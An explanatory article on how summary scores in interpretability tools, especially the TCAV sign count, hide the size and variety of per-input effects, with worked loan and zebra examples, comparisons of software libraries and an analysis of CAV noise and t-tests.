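# How Summary Scores in Interpretability Tools Hide the Size and Variety of Effects

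## From many measurements to one number

Interpretability research studies how a trained machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. Most of its tools work on one input at a time. A researcher runs the model on a photograph, a sentence or a loan application and measures how much the output depended on a feature of the input (such as the applicant's income), a human concept (such as stripes) or a component inside the model. The result is a per-input score. Few people want to read thousands of these, so the researcher combines them into one number, a summary score, which is often the only number a reader sees.

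Reducing many measurements to one number can hide the effects' magnitude (how large they are in units of the model's output) and their heterogeneity (how they differ in size or direction from one input to the next). How much information about each is lost depends on the summary's arithmetic, which is simple enough to check by hand.

### What a tool measures on a single input

A neural network takes its input as numbers, and each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The final layer produces a raw number, called a logit, for each possible answer, and a standard formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. An image classifier has one logit for "zebra" and another for "horse", and a language model has one for every word or word fragment that could come next. The probabilities depend only on the differences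 between logits. Raising one logit by $x$ while another stays fixed multiplies the odds of the first answer relative to the second by $e^x$, so an increase of 1 multiplies those odds by about 2.7.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a mechanical reason to measure in logits, even though probabilities are easier to grasp. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the output is roughly a sum of what the components write into it. A component can therefore easily add a fixed amount to a logit, but not to a probability. Adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

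The per-input measurement that takes the least compute is a gradient, the rate at which a logit changes as a number in the input or inside the model changes slightly. If the gradient for an activation is 0.3, raising that activation by 0.1 should raise the logit by about 0.03. This estimate may be less accurate for larger changes, because the gradient is the slope at only one point. Researchers who want to test thousands of components often still use gradients to estimate the effects of larger changes and then, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes, make the actual change only for the most promising candidates.

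Attribution instead aims to split one prediction into contributions from separate features, which always requires a point of comparison. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the quantity to be split as $f(x) - f(x')$, the model's output on the input minus its output on a baseline $x'$. The baseline can be a blank input, the population average or something else, and the choice can change the sign of a contribution. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the logit for approving a loan for every unit of income, and an applicant has 6 units. Income's contribution is +3 against a baseline of zero and −1 against an average income of 8, and both values are correct.

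In ablation, the researcher replaces part of the model's internal activity, runs the model again, and sees how the output changes. The replacement may be zero, the component's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on another input. Zero is the simplest choice and the hardest to justify because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Using the activation from another input is also called activation patching. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the researcher runs a language model on "The Louvre is in", saves one layer's activations, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activations in place of the original ones. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that layer carries information about the landmark.

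The result is a statement such as "this attention head contributes +0.5", where a head is a component that moves information between the words of a text, and +0.5 is the change in the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether the head would still contribute +0.5 if another head earlier in the model changed, and show that patching one place at a time cannot in general answer that. When they tested this directly on one well-studied pair of heads in GPT-2 small, an old and small language model, the effect changed by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run. Methods also disagree with each other, and Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below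 0.5. A summary inherits these problems, but the problems described next would remain even if every per-input score were perfect.

### Why anyone summarises

People who use interpretability tools usually want to understand the model as a whole, not its output for one applicant or one sentence. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes local methods, which explain individual predictions, from global methods, which describe how the model behaves on average over the whole range of its data. Someone choosing between two models, or deciding which component to study next, needs a global method.

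Researchers also average because there are so many measurements. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so patching each of them on a thousand prompts gives 144,000 numbers. Averaging also reduces the influence of quirks in single prompts, such as an odd name that makes a head matter on one sentence. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) say that ablation and patching naturally support claims about a set of prompts, such as how much an edit changes a word's probability on average over the prompts tested. It is a separate and harder claim to say what the model would have done on one particular prompt under an edit that nobody made.

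So summarising is reasonable. The trouble starts when a reader takes the summary for a description of the individual effects.

### Three summaries, five models

Write $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for the per-input scores of one feature on $n$ inputs. Three basic summaries recur throughout interpretability work, alone or inside more elaborate formulas:

- the fraction positive, $\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : s_i > 0\}$, which counts how often the feature pushed the output up;
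- the signed mean, $\frac{1}{n}\sum s_i$, in which pushes up and pushes down offset one another;
- the mean absolute value, $\frac{1}{n}\sum |s_i|$, which drops the minus signs before averaging.

The TCAV score, a popular measure of a model's use of a concept, is the fraction of inputs for which the model's sensitivity to that concept is positive. Averages of ablation effects are commonly signed means. Rankings of features by importance tend to use the mean absolute value. For example, *Explainable detection of depression in Arabic tweets* ranks the words that drive a classifier by their mean absolute attribution over 616 test cases.

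Suppose five hypothetical models decide on loans, and each is run on the same ten applicants. The feature is the applicant's postcode, and the per-input score is how far, in logits, the postcode pushes the model towards or away from refusal.

| Model | Effect on the ten applicants (logits) | Fraction positive | Signed mean | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten at +0.01 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
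| B | ten at +1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | nine at +0.1, one at −0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 |
| D | five at +1, five at −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| E | one at +10, nine at 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

Models A and B have the same fraction positive, the highest possible. In model A the postcode raises each applicant's odds of refusal by 1%, which nobody would notice. In model B it multiplies them by 2.7. The fraction positive hides this difference in size because it reduces each effect to yes or no before averaging, as accuracy does with answers. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against such all-or-nothing measures when researchers are looking for the components that matter. A real contributor can look irrelevant because it never moves an answer over the threshold, and one contributor among many can look decisive because it happens to be the one that does.

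Models C and D both have a signed mean of zero, as would a model that didn't use postcodes. But in model D, the postcode multiplies the odds of refusal by 2.7 for five applicants and divides them by 2.7 for the other five. In model C, it raises the odds slightly for nine applicants and lowers them sharply for the tenth, and these effects cancel out.

Taking absolute values stops positive and negative effects from cancelling, but it also gives B, D and E the same score of 1. The score hides the difference in direction between B and D. The postcode effect is the same size in both, but it counts against everybody in B, while in D it counts against half the applicants and favours the other half. The score also hides the difference in spread between B and E. In E, the postcode has no effect for nine people and multiplies the tenth person's odds of refusal by about 22,000, which makes refusal almost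 certain. The signed mean doesn't separate B from E either, since both score 1 on that too. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, would separate all three models, because it is 0 for B, 1 for D and 3 for E.

Printing all three summaries does not always distinguish models whose effects are spread differently. It does for these five models, because no two rows of the table agree on every column. But a sixth model with one effect of +9.1 and nine of +0.1 would have a fraction positive of 1.0, a signed mean of 1 and a mean absolute value of 1, the same as model B, even though nearly all of its effect falls on one applicant.

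Similar patterns appear in real models. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) used the health records of 14,407 Americans to train a model to predict risk of death. They then put a bar chart of mean absolute attributions next to a plot with one dot per person. For many medical tests, the dots trailed off in a long tail to the right. Those tests ranked low in the bar chart because they changed the prediction little for most people, though they changed it enormously for a few. The bars combined the size of an effect with how common it was, so a rare, large effect looked like a common, small one.

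In a case from October 2026, the average had the wrong sign for nearly everything it averaged. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*, disturbed either the early or the late layers of language models and compared the loss of accuracy on school-maths solutions with the loss on Wikipedia text. In all five models the early layers appeared relatively more important for the maths, which could be read as a finding about where mathematical reasoning happens. The researchers then split the results for three of the models by the kind of text fragment the model had to predict, and only blank spaces showed a positive contrast (early layers relatively more important for maths). In one of the three, Qwen2.5-7B, the contrast was +0.025 overall (in units of accuracy, where 1 is everything right), +0.518 for blanks alone and −0.025 without the blanks.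 Blanks made up about 8% of the fragments to be predicted in the maths texts and 2.5% in the Wikipedia texts. The positive contrast arose because disturbing the late layers made the models guess a space at most positions in the maths texts, and quite often a space was correct.

### The same problem in medicine

Statisticians know this difficulty from studying treatments, which they usually summarize by the average treatment effect, the mean of a treatment's effects on individual patients. *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) presents four graphs of individual effects, all with an average of 0.1. In the first, every person gains exactly 0.1. In the second, the gains range from 0 to 0.2. The third has large effects in both directions. In the fourth, almost nobody responds, but a few people respond strongly. The graphs are modeled on four scatterplots that Francis Anscombe published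 in 1973, which look very different but have the same correlation.

In their drug example, 30% of patients survive without the drug and 55% survive with it. Among 1,000 patients, the drug may have saved 250 who would otherwise have died and killed none, or it may have saved 350 and killed 100. The average benefit is 25 percentage points in both cases, but no individual patient received that benefit. The average also depends on the mix of patients in the trial, so a different mix would give a different number for the same drug. A summary score likewise depends on the mix of inputs used to compute it.

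Training does not seem to prevent this mistake. *confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, accepts that there is clear evidence that people, including experts, confuse certainty about an average with certainty about individual outcomes. One remedy is to think about the individuals first. In *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) advise researchers planning a trial to start with the effect $X$ they expect when the treatment works as intended, allow for a range of responses centred on half of that, and assume by default that half of the people will not respond at all. The expected average is then $0.5 \times 0.5X$, a quarter of the effect they started with.

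Gelman and colleagues list good reasons for the average effect's popularity. A randomised trial gives an unbiased estimate of it. Under reasonable assumptions, estimating a difference between subgroups takes 16 times as many people as estimating the overall effect. Most importantly, individual effects generally can't be observed, because no patient can both take the drug and not take it under otherwise identical conditions.

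That last reason does not carry over to neural networks. A researcher can run a model on a prompt, then ablate a component and run it again with everything else unchanged. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for damage to their own layers, describes causal analysis in networks as almost the opposite of the usual kind, because the experimenter can read every variable and repeat interventions at will. The remaining reasons to average are convenience and the steadier estimate that comes from many prompts. But a researcher who computes a mean over ten thousand prompts has already measured ten thousand individual effects, and can plot them with almost no extra work.

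## Counting signs: the TCAV score

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, estimates whether a human concept such as "striped" matters to one of a classifier's answers, such as "zebra". It measures the concept's influence on that answer for each zebra photograph, then keeps only the plus or minus sign.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) because image classifiers work on pixel values, which mean little to people. They wanted a tool that people with little machine-learning expertise could use to ask about any concept in an existing model without retraining it.

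### From striped pictures to a zebra score

A researcher starts by collecting pictures that show the concept, such as shirts, wallpaper and flags for "striped". The network doesn't need to have been trained on a "striped" label. Kim and colleagues found that 30 pictures from an image search engine were sometimes enough. The researcher also collects random pictures for contrast.

The network processes both sets, and the researcher records the activations at one layer. If the layer has 1,000 neurons, each picture becomes a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the striped pictures from the random ones with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector (CAV), written $v$, is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the striped side. Kim and colleagues give it a length of 1.

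A researcher can check that a CAV captures the intended concept by sorting pictures by how closely their activations line up with it. In one such check, sorting pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO" put pinstripes in the top three places. When training a CAV for stripes, a researcher can also replace the random pictures with pictures of competing concepts, such as dots and meshes, so that the CAV points from those textures towards stripes.

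Next come the zebra photographs. Write $f(x)$ for the activations of photograph $x$ at the chosen layer, and $h$ for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the zebra logit. The concept sensitivity is

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v.$$

This is the rate at which the zebra logit rises when the activations move in the striped direction. Nobody paints extra stripes on the photograph, because only the activations move. The TCAV score for the set $X$ of zebra photographs is

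$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\#\{x \in X : S(x) > 0\}}{\#X}.$$

If the sensitivity is positive for 180 of 200 photographs, the score is 0.9, whatever the size of the sensitivities. Kim and colleagues note directly below their formula that the score depends only on the sign and that "one could also use a different metric that considers the magnitude". They preferred the count because it is easy to interpret for a whole class of inputs.

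Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a CAV, so Kim and colleagues train many CAVs for each concept, typically 500, each against a different random set. They discard the concept if its scores don't differ consistently from 0.5. In the image classifier GoogleNet, this test removed a misleadingly high score for "dotted" in one layer. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" ranked as the most important concept for zebras. The test checks whether a score repeats, so a tiny effect can pass if its sign is consistent.

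### When the score can only be 0 or 1

Many image classifiers end with a linear step, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the activations in the second-to-last (penultimate) layer:

$$h(a) = w \cdot a + b.$$

If the researcher computes the TCAV score at that layer, the gradient of $h$ is $w$ for every photograph. The sensitivity is then also the same for every photograph. Since $v$ has length 1,

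$$S(x) = w \cdot v = \|w\| \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the CAV and the class's weights. Either all the photographs count as positive or none do. The score is 1 if $\cos\theta$ is above zero and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the zebra weights have length 2. The striped CAV has a cosine of 0.8 with them, and a CAV for "grassland" has a cosine of 0.001, so the sensitivities are 1.6 and 0.002. With the other logits fixed, moving one unit along the striped CAV multiplies the odds of "zebra" by about 5, while moving one unit along the grassland CAV multiplies them by 1.002. Both concepts score exactly 1, however many photographs are tested. If the grassland cosine were −0.001 instead, the grassland score would drop from 1 to 0.

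A cosine is hardly ever exactly zero. The penultimate layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 2,048 activations, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 or −0.02. So even a meaningless CAV gets a score of 0 or 1 at this layer, and the only way to detect that it is meaningless is to repeat the test with other CAVs.

Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove the all-or-nothing rule and use it to compute the score faster. If all photographs have the same sensitivity, one multiplication of $w$ by $v$ gives the score without running any of them through the network. They propose the penultimate layer as the default layer for measuring, and as a stand-in for the other layers near the end of the network. This saved between 12% and 32% of the running time in their tests on three image classifiers. The saving matters most for people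 who compute concept scores repeatedly while a model is training.

At that layer, all the photographs have the same sensitivity to a given concept, so the shortcut loses no variety in the sensitivities. Photographs still differ in how far their activations lie along the CAV, and so in how much the concept adds to the logit, but the sensitivity doesn't include this. The score does lose the size of the sensitivity. E-TCAV computes $w \cdot v$, which is 1.6 for stripes and 0.002 for grassland in the example, and then reduces each value to 1. It could print the product as well with no extra computing.

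Such a layer can still have a score between 0 and 1 when researchers average over many CAVs, but that score is the fraction of CAVs that scored 1, and the images don't affect it. Aslam and colleagues tested the concept "necktie" on photographs of people without blonde hair, using 30 CAVs for each layer. With a standard linear classifier, the last layer before the pooling step in Inception v3 had an average score of 0.533 and a standard deviation of 0.507. Only averaging and a weighted sum come after that layer, so each CAV must score 0 or 1. Sixteen ones and fourteen zeros give exactly that mean and standard deviation. The 0.533 therefore doesn't mean that the concept had a positive effect on 53% of the photographs.

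Aslam and colleagues measured how well the penultimate layer can stand in for earlier ones. They defined agreement between two layers as 1 minus the difference between their TCAV scores, averaged over concepts. Agreement was mostly above 0.75 for the four layers before the penultimate one, with some large exceptions. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it fell from 1.000 to 0.244 over five layers with the kind of CAV they recommend by default. With a standard classifier, agreement was higher but still ended at 0.443. For the DenseNet-121 network on photographs of celebrities, agreement was only 0.200 at the layer nearest the penultimate one.

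High agreement isn't much evidence of similar effect sizes either. Two layers that both score 1 agree perfectly, even if moving along the CAV changes the logit a hundred times more in one than in the other. For RoBERTa, a language model whose final block isn't linear, Aslam and colleagues chose a later layer inside that block, with only a linear step after it. They suggest doing the same for other models with a nonlinear ending. The shortcut can then be used on almost any model, but the resulting score is still all-or-nothing.

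The result changes a little with the exact quantity that the software differentiates. According to the documentation of PyTorch Concepts' *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score*, a function in a software library for concept-based models, the official TCAV code uses the softmax cross-entropy loss instead of the logit. This loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the class. For a linear last step, the sensitivity of class $k$ then becomes

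$$S(x) = \sum_{j \neq k} p_j(x)\,(w_k - w_j) \cdot v,$$

where $p_j(x)$ is the probability the model gives to a rival class $j$. With two classes the sum has one term, whose sign is the same for every photograph, so the score is still 0 or 1. With more classes it can fall in between. If stripes favour "zebra" over "horse" but "tiger" over "zebra", the sign for each photograph depends on which rival the model found more plausible. The score is still exactly 1 if the CAV lines up even slightly better with the zebra weights than with those of every rival.

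### How people read the number

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual reading, in which a score near 1 means a mostly positive influence, 0.5 a neutral one and 0 a mostly negative one. The formula doesn't quite support this reading, because a sensitivity of exactly zero isn't positive. A concept with no effect on any photograph therefore scores 0, the same as one that always counts against the class.

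A score of 0.5 is ambiguous too. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), which compares ways of computing CAVs, treats 0.5 as minimal influence and reports the distance from it, $|\text{TCAV} - 0.5|$. But this distance would also be zero if large effects were split evenly between positive and negative, as they were for model D in the loan example.

A high score also doesn't necessarily mean a large effect, because the score doesn't depend on how much a concept changes the probability of a class. Readers can easily confuse the two, and the method's inventors have sometimes described the score as if it measured size. In the introduction to their published code, Kim and colleagues say that TCAV can show "how much race or gender was important" to a classifier. Domino Data Lab, a software company, quotes a talk in which Kim asked how much the probability of "zebra" would change if a picture became a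 little more striped. "If it changes a lot, it's an important concept," Kim said, before defining the score as the ratio of pictures for which stripes raised the probability.

The difference matters most when the concept is sensitive. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021), which Kim co-authored, tested an image classifier on 100 pictures labelled "basketball". Ball, jersey, floor and hoop each had a TCAV score of 1, while perceived race scored 0.91 and perceived gender 0.85. A reader might conclude from these scores that perceived race affects the classifier's output nearly as much as the ball does.

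Schrouff and colleagues then used a measure that keeps the size of each effect. The ball had the largest effect, followed by the hoop, then the floor and the jersey. They couldn't tell the effects of race and gender apart from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. They warn that this doesn't prove the classifier unbiased. The linear classifier behind the race CAV was right only 75% of the time, compared with about 99% for the basketball concepts, so a poor CAV may explain part of the weak result for race.

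The same thing happened with low scores for "zebra". On the measure that keeps size, the results for "zigzagged" and "dotted" both overlapped with those for shuffled labels, even though their TCAV scores of 0.0002 and 0.176 look like strong evidence that these textures count against "zebra".

### What the software reports

Most people use TCAV through a software library, and the libraries differ in what they return. In the official code, `plot_results()` draws one bar per concept and layer. The height of the bar is the average fraction of examples with positive sensitivity, and an asterisk replaces the bar when the result isn't statistically significant. The chart doesn't show how large the sensitivities are.

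Xplique, a library for TensorFlow models, also returns the fraction positive, and correctly describes it as the percentage of samples for which more of the concept raises the class logit. To see the sizes, users must call a separate function that returns the sensitivity of each sample. Users can choose the layer by its index, and the documentation's example is −1, the last layer, where the all-or-nothing rule is most likely to apply.

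PyTorch Concepts returns only the fraction of inputs with positive sensitivity to the concept. According to its documentation, a score far from 0.5 indicates that the concept is relevant to the answer. By that standard, the grassland concept has the highest possible relevance, even though its cosine is only 0.001.

Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch models, returns a "sign count", which is the TCAV score, and a "magnitude". The documentation defines the magnitude as the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the sensitivities. This share lies between 0 and 1 and gives large sensitivities more weight than small ones.

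The source code instead computes the magnitude as a plain signed mean of the sensitivities. The table below compares both versions of the magnitude with the sign count, using the effects of models A to D from the loan example as sensitivities.

| Ten sensitivities | Sign count | Magnitude as documented | Magnitude as computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten at +0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| ten at +1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
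| nine at +0.1, one at −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| five at +1, five at −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The documented version gives the first two rows the same value, so it doesn't measure magnitude in the ordinary sense. It would be useful for the third row, where one large negative sensitivity balances nine small positive ones. The computed version gives the first two rows different values, but it can be negative or far above 1, and opposite effects cancel.

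The sample output in Captum's documentation appears to come from the documented formula. In each of its four examples, the magnitudes for a pair of concepts add up to 1, as in 0.6613 and 0.3387. Shares add up to 1 when the two CAVs point in opposite directions, whereas signed means would add up to 0. A user who relies on the documentation could therefore conclude from a mean sensitivity of 0.66 that two thirds of the total effect was positive.

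Captum's tutorial applies TCAV to a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. It plots the sign count by default and states that the higher the score, the more important the concept. The tutorial uses three sentences for each type of review, so the score for any one CAV can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. It compares the scores for positive adjectives with those for neutral text, and treats a p-value below 0.05 as evidence that the concept is important for the prediction.

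### What it costs to keep the size

The simplest alternative is to average the sensitivities themselves, as Captum's code does, or to report the sensitivity for each input. Either would separate stripes from grassland. But sensitivities are measured in logits per unit of activation, and a unit of activation has no fixed meaning.

Suppose someone multiplies all the activations in a layer by 10 and divides the weights applied to them by 10. The network's outputs stay the same, but a step of length 1 is now a tenth as large relative to the activations, so every sensitivity falls to a tenth of its old value. A mean sensitivity of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.05. Layers of a real network also differ in scale, so a larger mean in one layer than in another isn't evidence that the concept matters more there.

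The length of the CAV causes a similar problem, because doubling it doubles the "magnitude". Kim and colleagues avoid this by fixing the length at 1, but Captum's code uses the linear classifier's weights without rescaling them. In a support vector machine, a common linear classifier, a wider gap between the two groups of examples gives a shorter weight vector, so a concept that the layer separates very clearly could get a lower magnitude for that reason alone.

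*CEBaB* (2022), a study of how real-world concepts affect language models, uses the raw sensitivity for each text and cites Kim and colleagues' remark in support. It compares the sensitivities with measured changes in probability, which can't be larger than 1. To put the two on a similar scale, it applies tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. A sensitivity of 0.1 hardly changes, but 3 becomes 0.995 and 30 becomes 1.000 to three decimal places. Whether differences in size remain visible therefore depends on the arbitrary unit of the raw sensitivities.

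Even in a good unit, a sensitivity is only a slope at one point. Schrouff and colleagues note that a large sensitivity may go with a small rise in the predicted probability, from 0.9 to 0.92, or a large one, from 0.1 to 0.9. Their solution, integrated conceptual sensitivity, multiplies the distance along the CAV from a baseline to the actual input by the average slope on the way. The baseline is a set of activations that represents missing information. If all activations become 10 times larger, the distance grows tenfold and the slope shrinks to a tenth, so the activations' unit cancels out and the score is in units of the model's output.

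For one type of baseline the formula is especially simple. Schrouff and colleagues subtract an amount $\lambda$ of the concept from the activations $a$, and the score becomes

$$h(a) - h(a - \lambda v),$$

the drop in the output when that much of the concept disappears. The cost is that somebody has to choose $\lambda$, or another baseline such as a black or white image. Schrouff and colleagues found that the range of scores varied with this choice.

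De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism of the sign count in *Visual-TCAV*. Their example is the class "golf ball", for which the concepts "grass" and "dimples" might have identical TCAV scores even if one contributes far more to the prediction. They also add up gradients along a path from a baseline, and average the results over about 200 pictures of a class. For one photograph of an ox that the network had labelled "dalmatian", the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit.

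De Santis and colleagues found raw logits hard to interpret, so they rescale the result for each picture. They divide the rise in a class's logit above the baseline by the largest rise for any class. The leading class therefore gets a 1 whether its logit rose by 2 or by 20. If "dimples" accounts for half of the rise, it scores 0.5 in both cases, even though it contributed 1 logit in the first and 10 in the second. They also keep only evidence in favour of a class, so the score can't show that a concept counts against it. The method measures a concept's share of one prediction much better than TCAV does, but it doesn't show the full size of the effect.

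Schnoor and colleagues remove the unit differently, by dividing each sensitivity by its standard deviation across possible CAVs. The result measures how certain the sign is, and even a very small effect can have a very certain sign.

Some evidence suggests that people benefit from seeing scores for individual inputs. Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a model would label each of 40 pictures a zebra. Participants who saw no explanation were right 69% of the time, those who saw concept scores for the class as a whole 65%, and those who also saw concept scores for each picture 82%. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that the task favoured individual scores because it was about individual pictures. But readers who want to know how a model will treat a particular case face a similar task.

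### The case for counting signs

The problem with units is also the best argument for counting signs. Multiplying a sensitivity by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so rescaling a layer or lengthening a CAV doesn't change the TCAV score. Schrouff and colleagues say TCAV was originally designed this way because the scale of the sensitivities isn't known in advance. The score also needs no baseline, and one extreme photograph among 200 can change it by at most 0.005 but could dominate a mean.

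The TCAV score is also easy to explain. People without technical training can understand a correct statement such as "More of this concept would raise the zebra logit in 90% of the photographs", as long as they don't take 90% as the size of the effect. Most of them would learn nothing from an average of 0.03 logits per unit of activation.

Some questions can be answered from the direction of an effect. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 to level 4. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2 had a fairly high TCAV score for level 1. The model often graded level 1 cases as level 2, which was consistent with confusion about this symptom, and the doctor they consulted wanted the model to give it less weight at level 1. The sign count was enough to find the likely problem, but deciding how much to reduce the weight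 would have required measuring the size of the effect.

Comparisons across layers are harder to defend. Kim and colleagues plot the scores layer by layer and interpret those near the end of the network as representing a more direct influence on the prediction. Although all the scores are unitless and lie between 0 and 1, the values they can take depend on the layer. In a middle layer, a score can take many values, depending on the mix of photographs, while at a layer that feeds the logit linearly, each CAV can score only 0 or 1. A rise from 0.8 at the first layer to 1 at the second doesn't necessarily mean that the concept has gained influence, because 0.8 wasn't a possible score at the second.

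## Noise near zero and tests of significance

A TCAV score depends on which random pictures the researcher draws for contrast. A different draw gives a slightly different CAV and slightly different sensitivities. For a strong concept this hardly matters, since a sensitivity of 1.6 stays positive if it moves by 0.01. But the same small change can turn a sensitivity of 0.002 into −0.008, and the photograph then counts as 0 instead of 1.

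Kim and colleagues dealt with this noise by averaging many runs and testing the results for significance. Others have since proposed softening the all-or-nothing count. These steps can make a score more reliable, but they don't recover the size of the effects.

### Why more data may not settle a sign

Schnoor and colleagues describe the noise with a simple model. For one photograph, the sensitivity $S$ varies from one CAV to the next around a true value $\mu$, with variance $\sigma^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples used to train the CAV. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the probability that the photograph counts as positive is

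$$P(S > 0) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

If $\mu$ is exactly zero, this probability is one half for every $N$. More examples bring $S$ closer to zero, but it is still equally likely to be positive or negative. The variance of the count stays at 1/4, the highest possible for a variable between 0 and 1.

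If $\mu$ is small but not zero, more data eventually helps. With $\mu = 0.01\sigma$, the photograph counts as positive 54% of the time at $N = 100$, 84% at $N = 10{,}000$ and 99.9% at $N = 90{,}000$. Few people train a CAV on 90,000 examples, so such a concept can look as unstable as a neutral one.

### How the noise shrinks

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how fast a CAV settles down. They kept the concept examples fixed and let only the number $N$ of random examples grow, because labelled pictures of a concept are scarce and random ones are cheap. For CAVs trained by logistic regression, they proved that

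$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma),$$

where $\beta_N$ is the CAV from $N$ random examples and $\beta_\infty$ is the vector it approaches. The proof assumes that such a limit exists and that the random examples surround the average concept example on all sides. Under a further technical condition, the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$. A sensitivity is a fixed gradient multiplied by the CAV, so its variance falls at the same rate. Ten times as many random examples should leave a tenth of the variance in both.

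They tested this on four types of data:

- photographs from ImageNet;
- census records, from which a small network predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000;
- film reviews;
- zebra photographs given to models that handle both images and text.

They varied $N$ from 10 to 300, trained 50 CAVs at each value and repeated the whole procedure ten times. The variance of the CAVs fell roughly as $1/N$ for every type of data. The variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off.

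Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this mainly to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity is at or near zero. Averaging over more photographs doesn't remove the problem, because all the photographs share one CAV and can flip sign together. If 40 of 200 zebra photographs are borderline and flip independently, the score has a standard deviation of about 0.016. If they all flip together, the score jumps by 0.2 and has a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation would be the same with 4,000 borderline photographs out of 20,000. When the rest of the network is linear, every photograph flips at once, as in the "necktie" example.

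The height of the plateau varies widely. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted curves of the form $a/N + b$ to many of their results, where $b$ is the variance that more random examples would not remove. The table uses these curves for one layer of an image classifier and one layer of a language model, with three ways of computing the CAV. The simplest way takes the difference between the average activations of the concept examples and the random examples. Under an exact $1/N$ law, the CAV variance at $N = 300$ would be 3% of its value at $N = 10$.

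| Layer | How the CAV is computed | CAV variance at $N = 300$, as a share of that at $N = 10$ | Standard deviation of the TCAV score at the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer 3 (photographs) | difference of means | 3% | 0.01 |
| | logistic regression | 13% | 0.02 |
| | support vector machine | 73% | 0.07 |
| BERT, layer 4 (film reviews) | difference of means | 3% | below 0.001 |
| | logistic regression | 21% | 0.15 |
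| | support vector machine | 51% | 0.19 |

Where the CAV kept getting more precise, the plateau in the score was low or absent. So borderline inputs probably don't explain all of the remaining noise, and some of it may come from CAVs that had stopped improving. This matters in practice because the original TCAV code uses a support vector machine by default.

Averaging over runs also reduces the noise. If $s$ independent runs each have variance $\sigma_T^2$, their mean has variance $\sigma_T^2/s$. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed this decline by dividing 2,000 random examples among more and more runs. The average is easier to reproduce than a single score but harder to interpret, because an average of 0.5 could mean that half the photographs are positive in every run or that every photograph is positive in half the runs.

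### What the t-test establishes

After many runs, Kim and colleagues use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. With $\bar{T}$ for the mean of $s$ scores and $d$ for their standard deviation, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{d/\sqrt{s}}.$$

Suppose 30 runs give a mean score of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Then $t = 0.03/0.0091 \approx 3.3$. If the true mean were 0.5, a $t$ at least this far from zero would occur about 0.3% of the time. The concept passes at both the usual 5% level and the 2.5% level that results from Kim and colleagues' correction for testing two hypotheses.

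The researcher has learned that sensitivities were positive in 53% of the combinations of a photograph and a CAV, and that this excess over half is unlikely to be an accident of the random pictures. The value of $t$ would still be 3.3 if every sensitivity were a thousand times larger.

The result also depends on the number of runs. With the same mean and standard deviation, 500 runs give a $t$ of 13.4, and even a mean score of 0.505 would pass at the 5% level. At a layer that feeds the logit linearly, $t$ can even be infinite. This happens if all 30 CAVs for "grassland" line up with the zebra weights, however slightly, because every score is then 1 and the standard deviation is 0.

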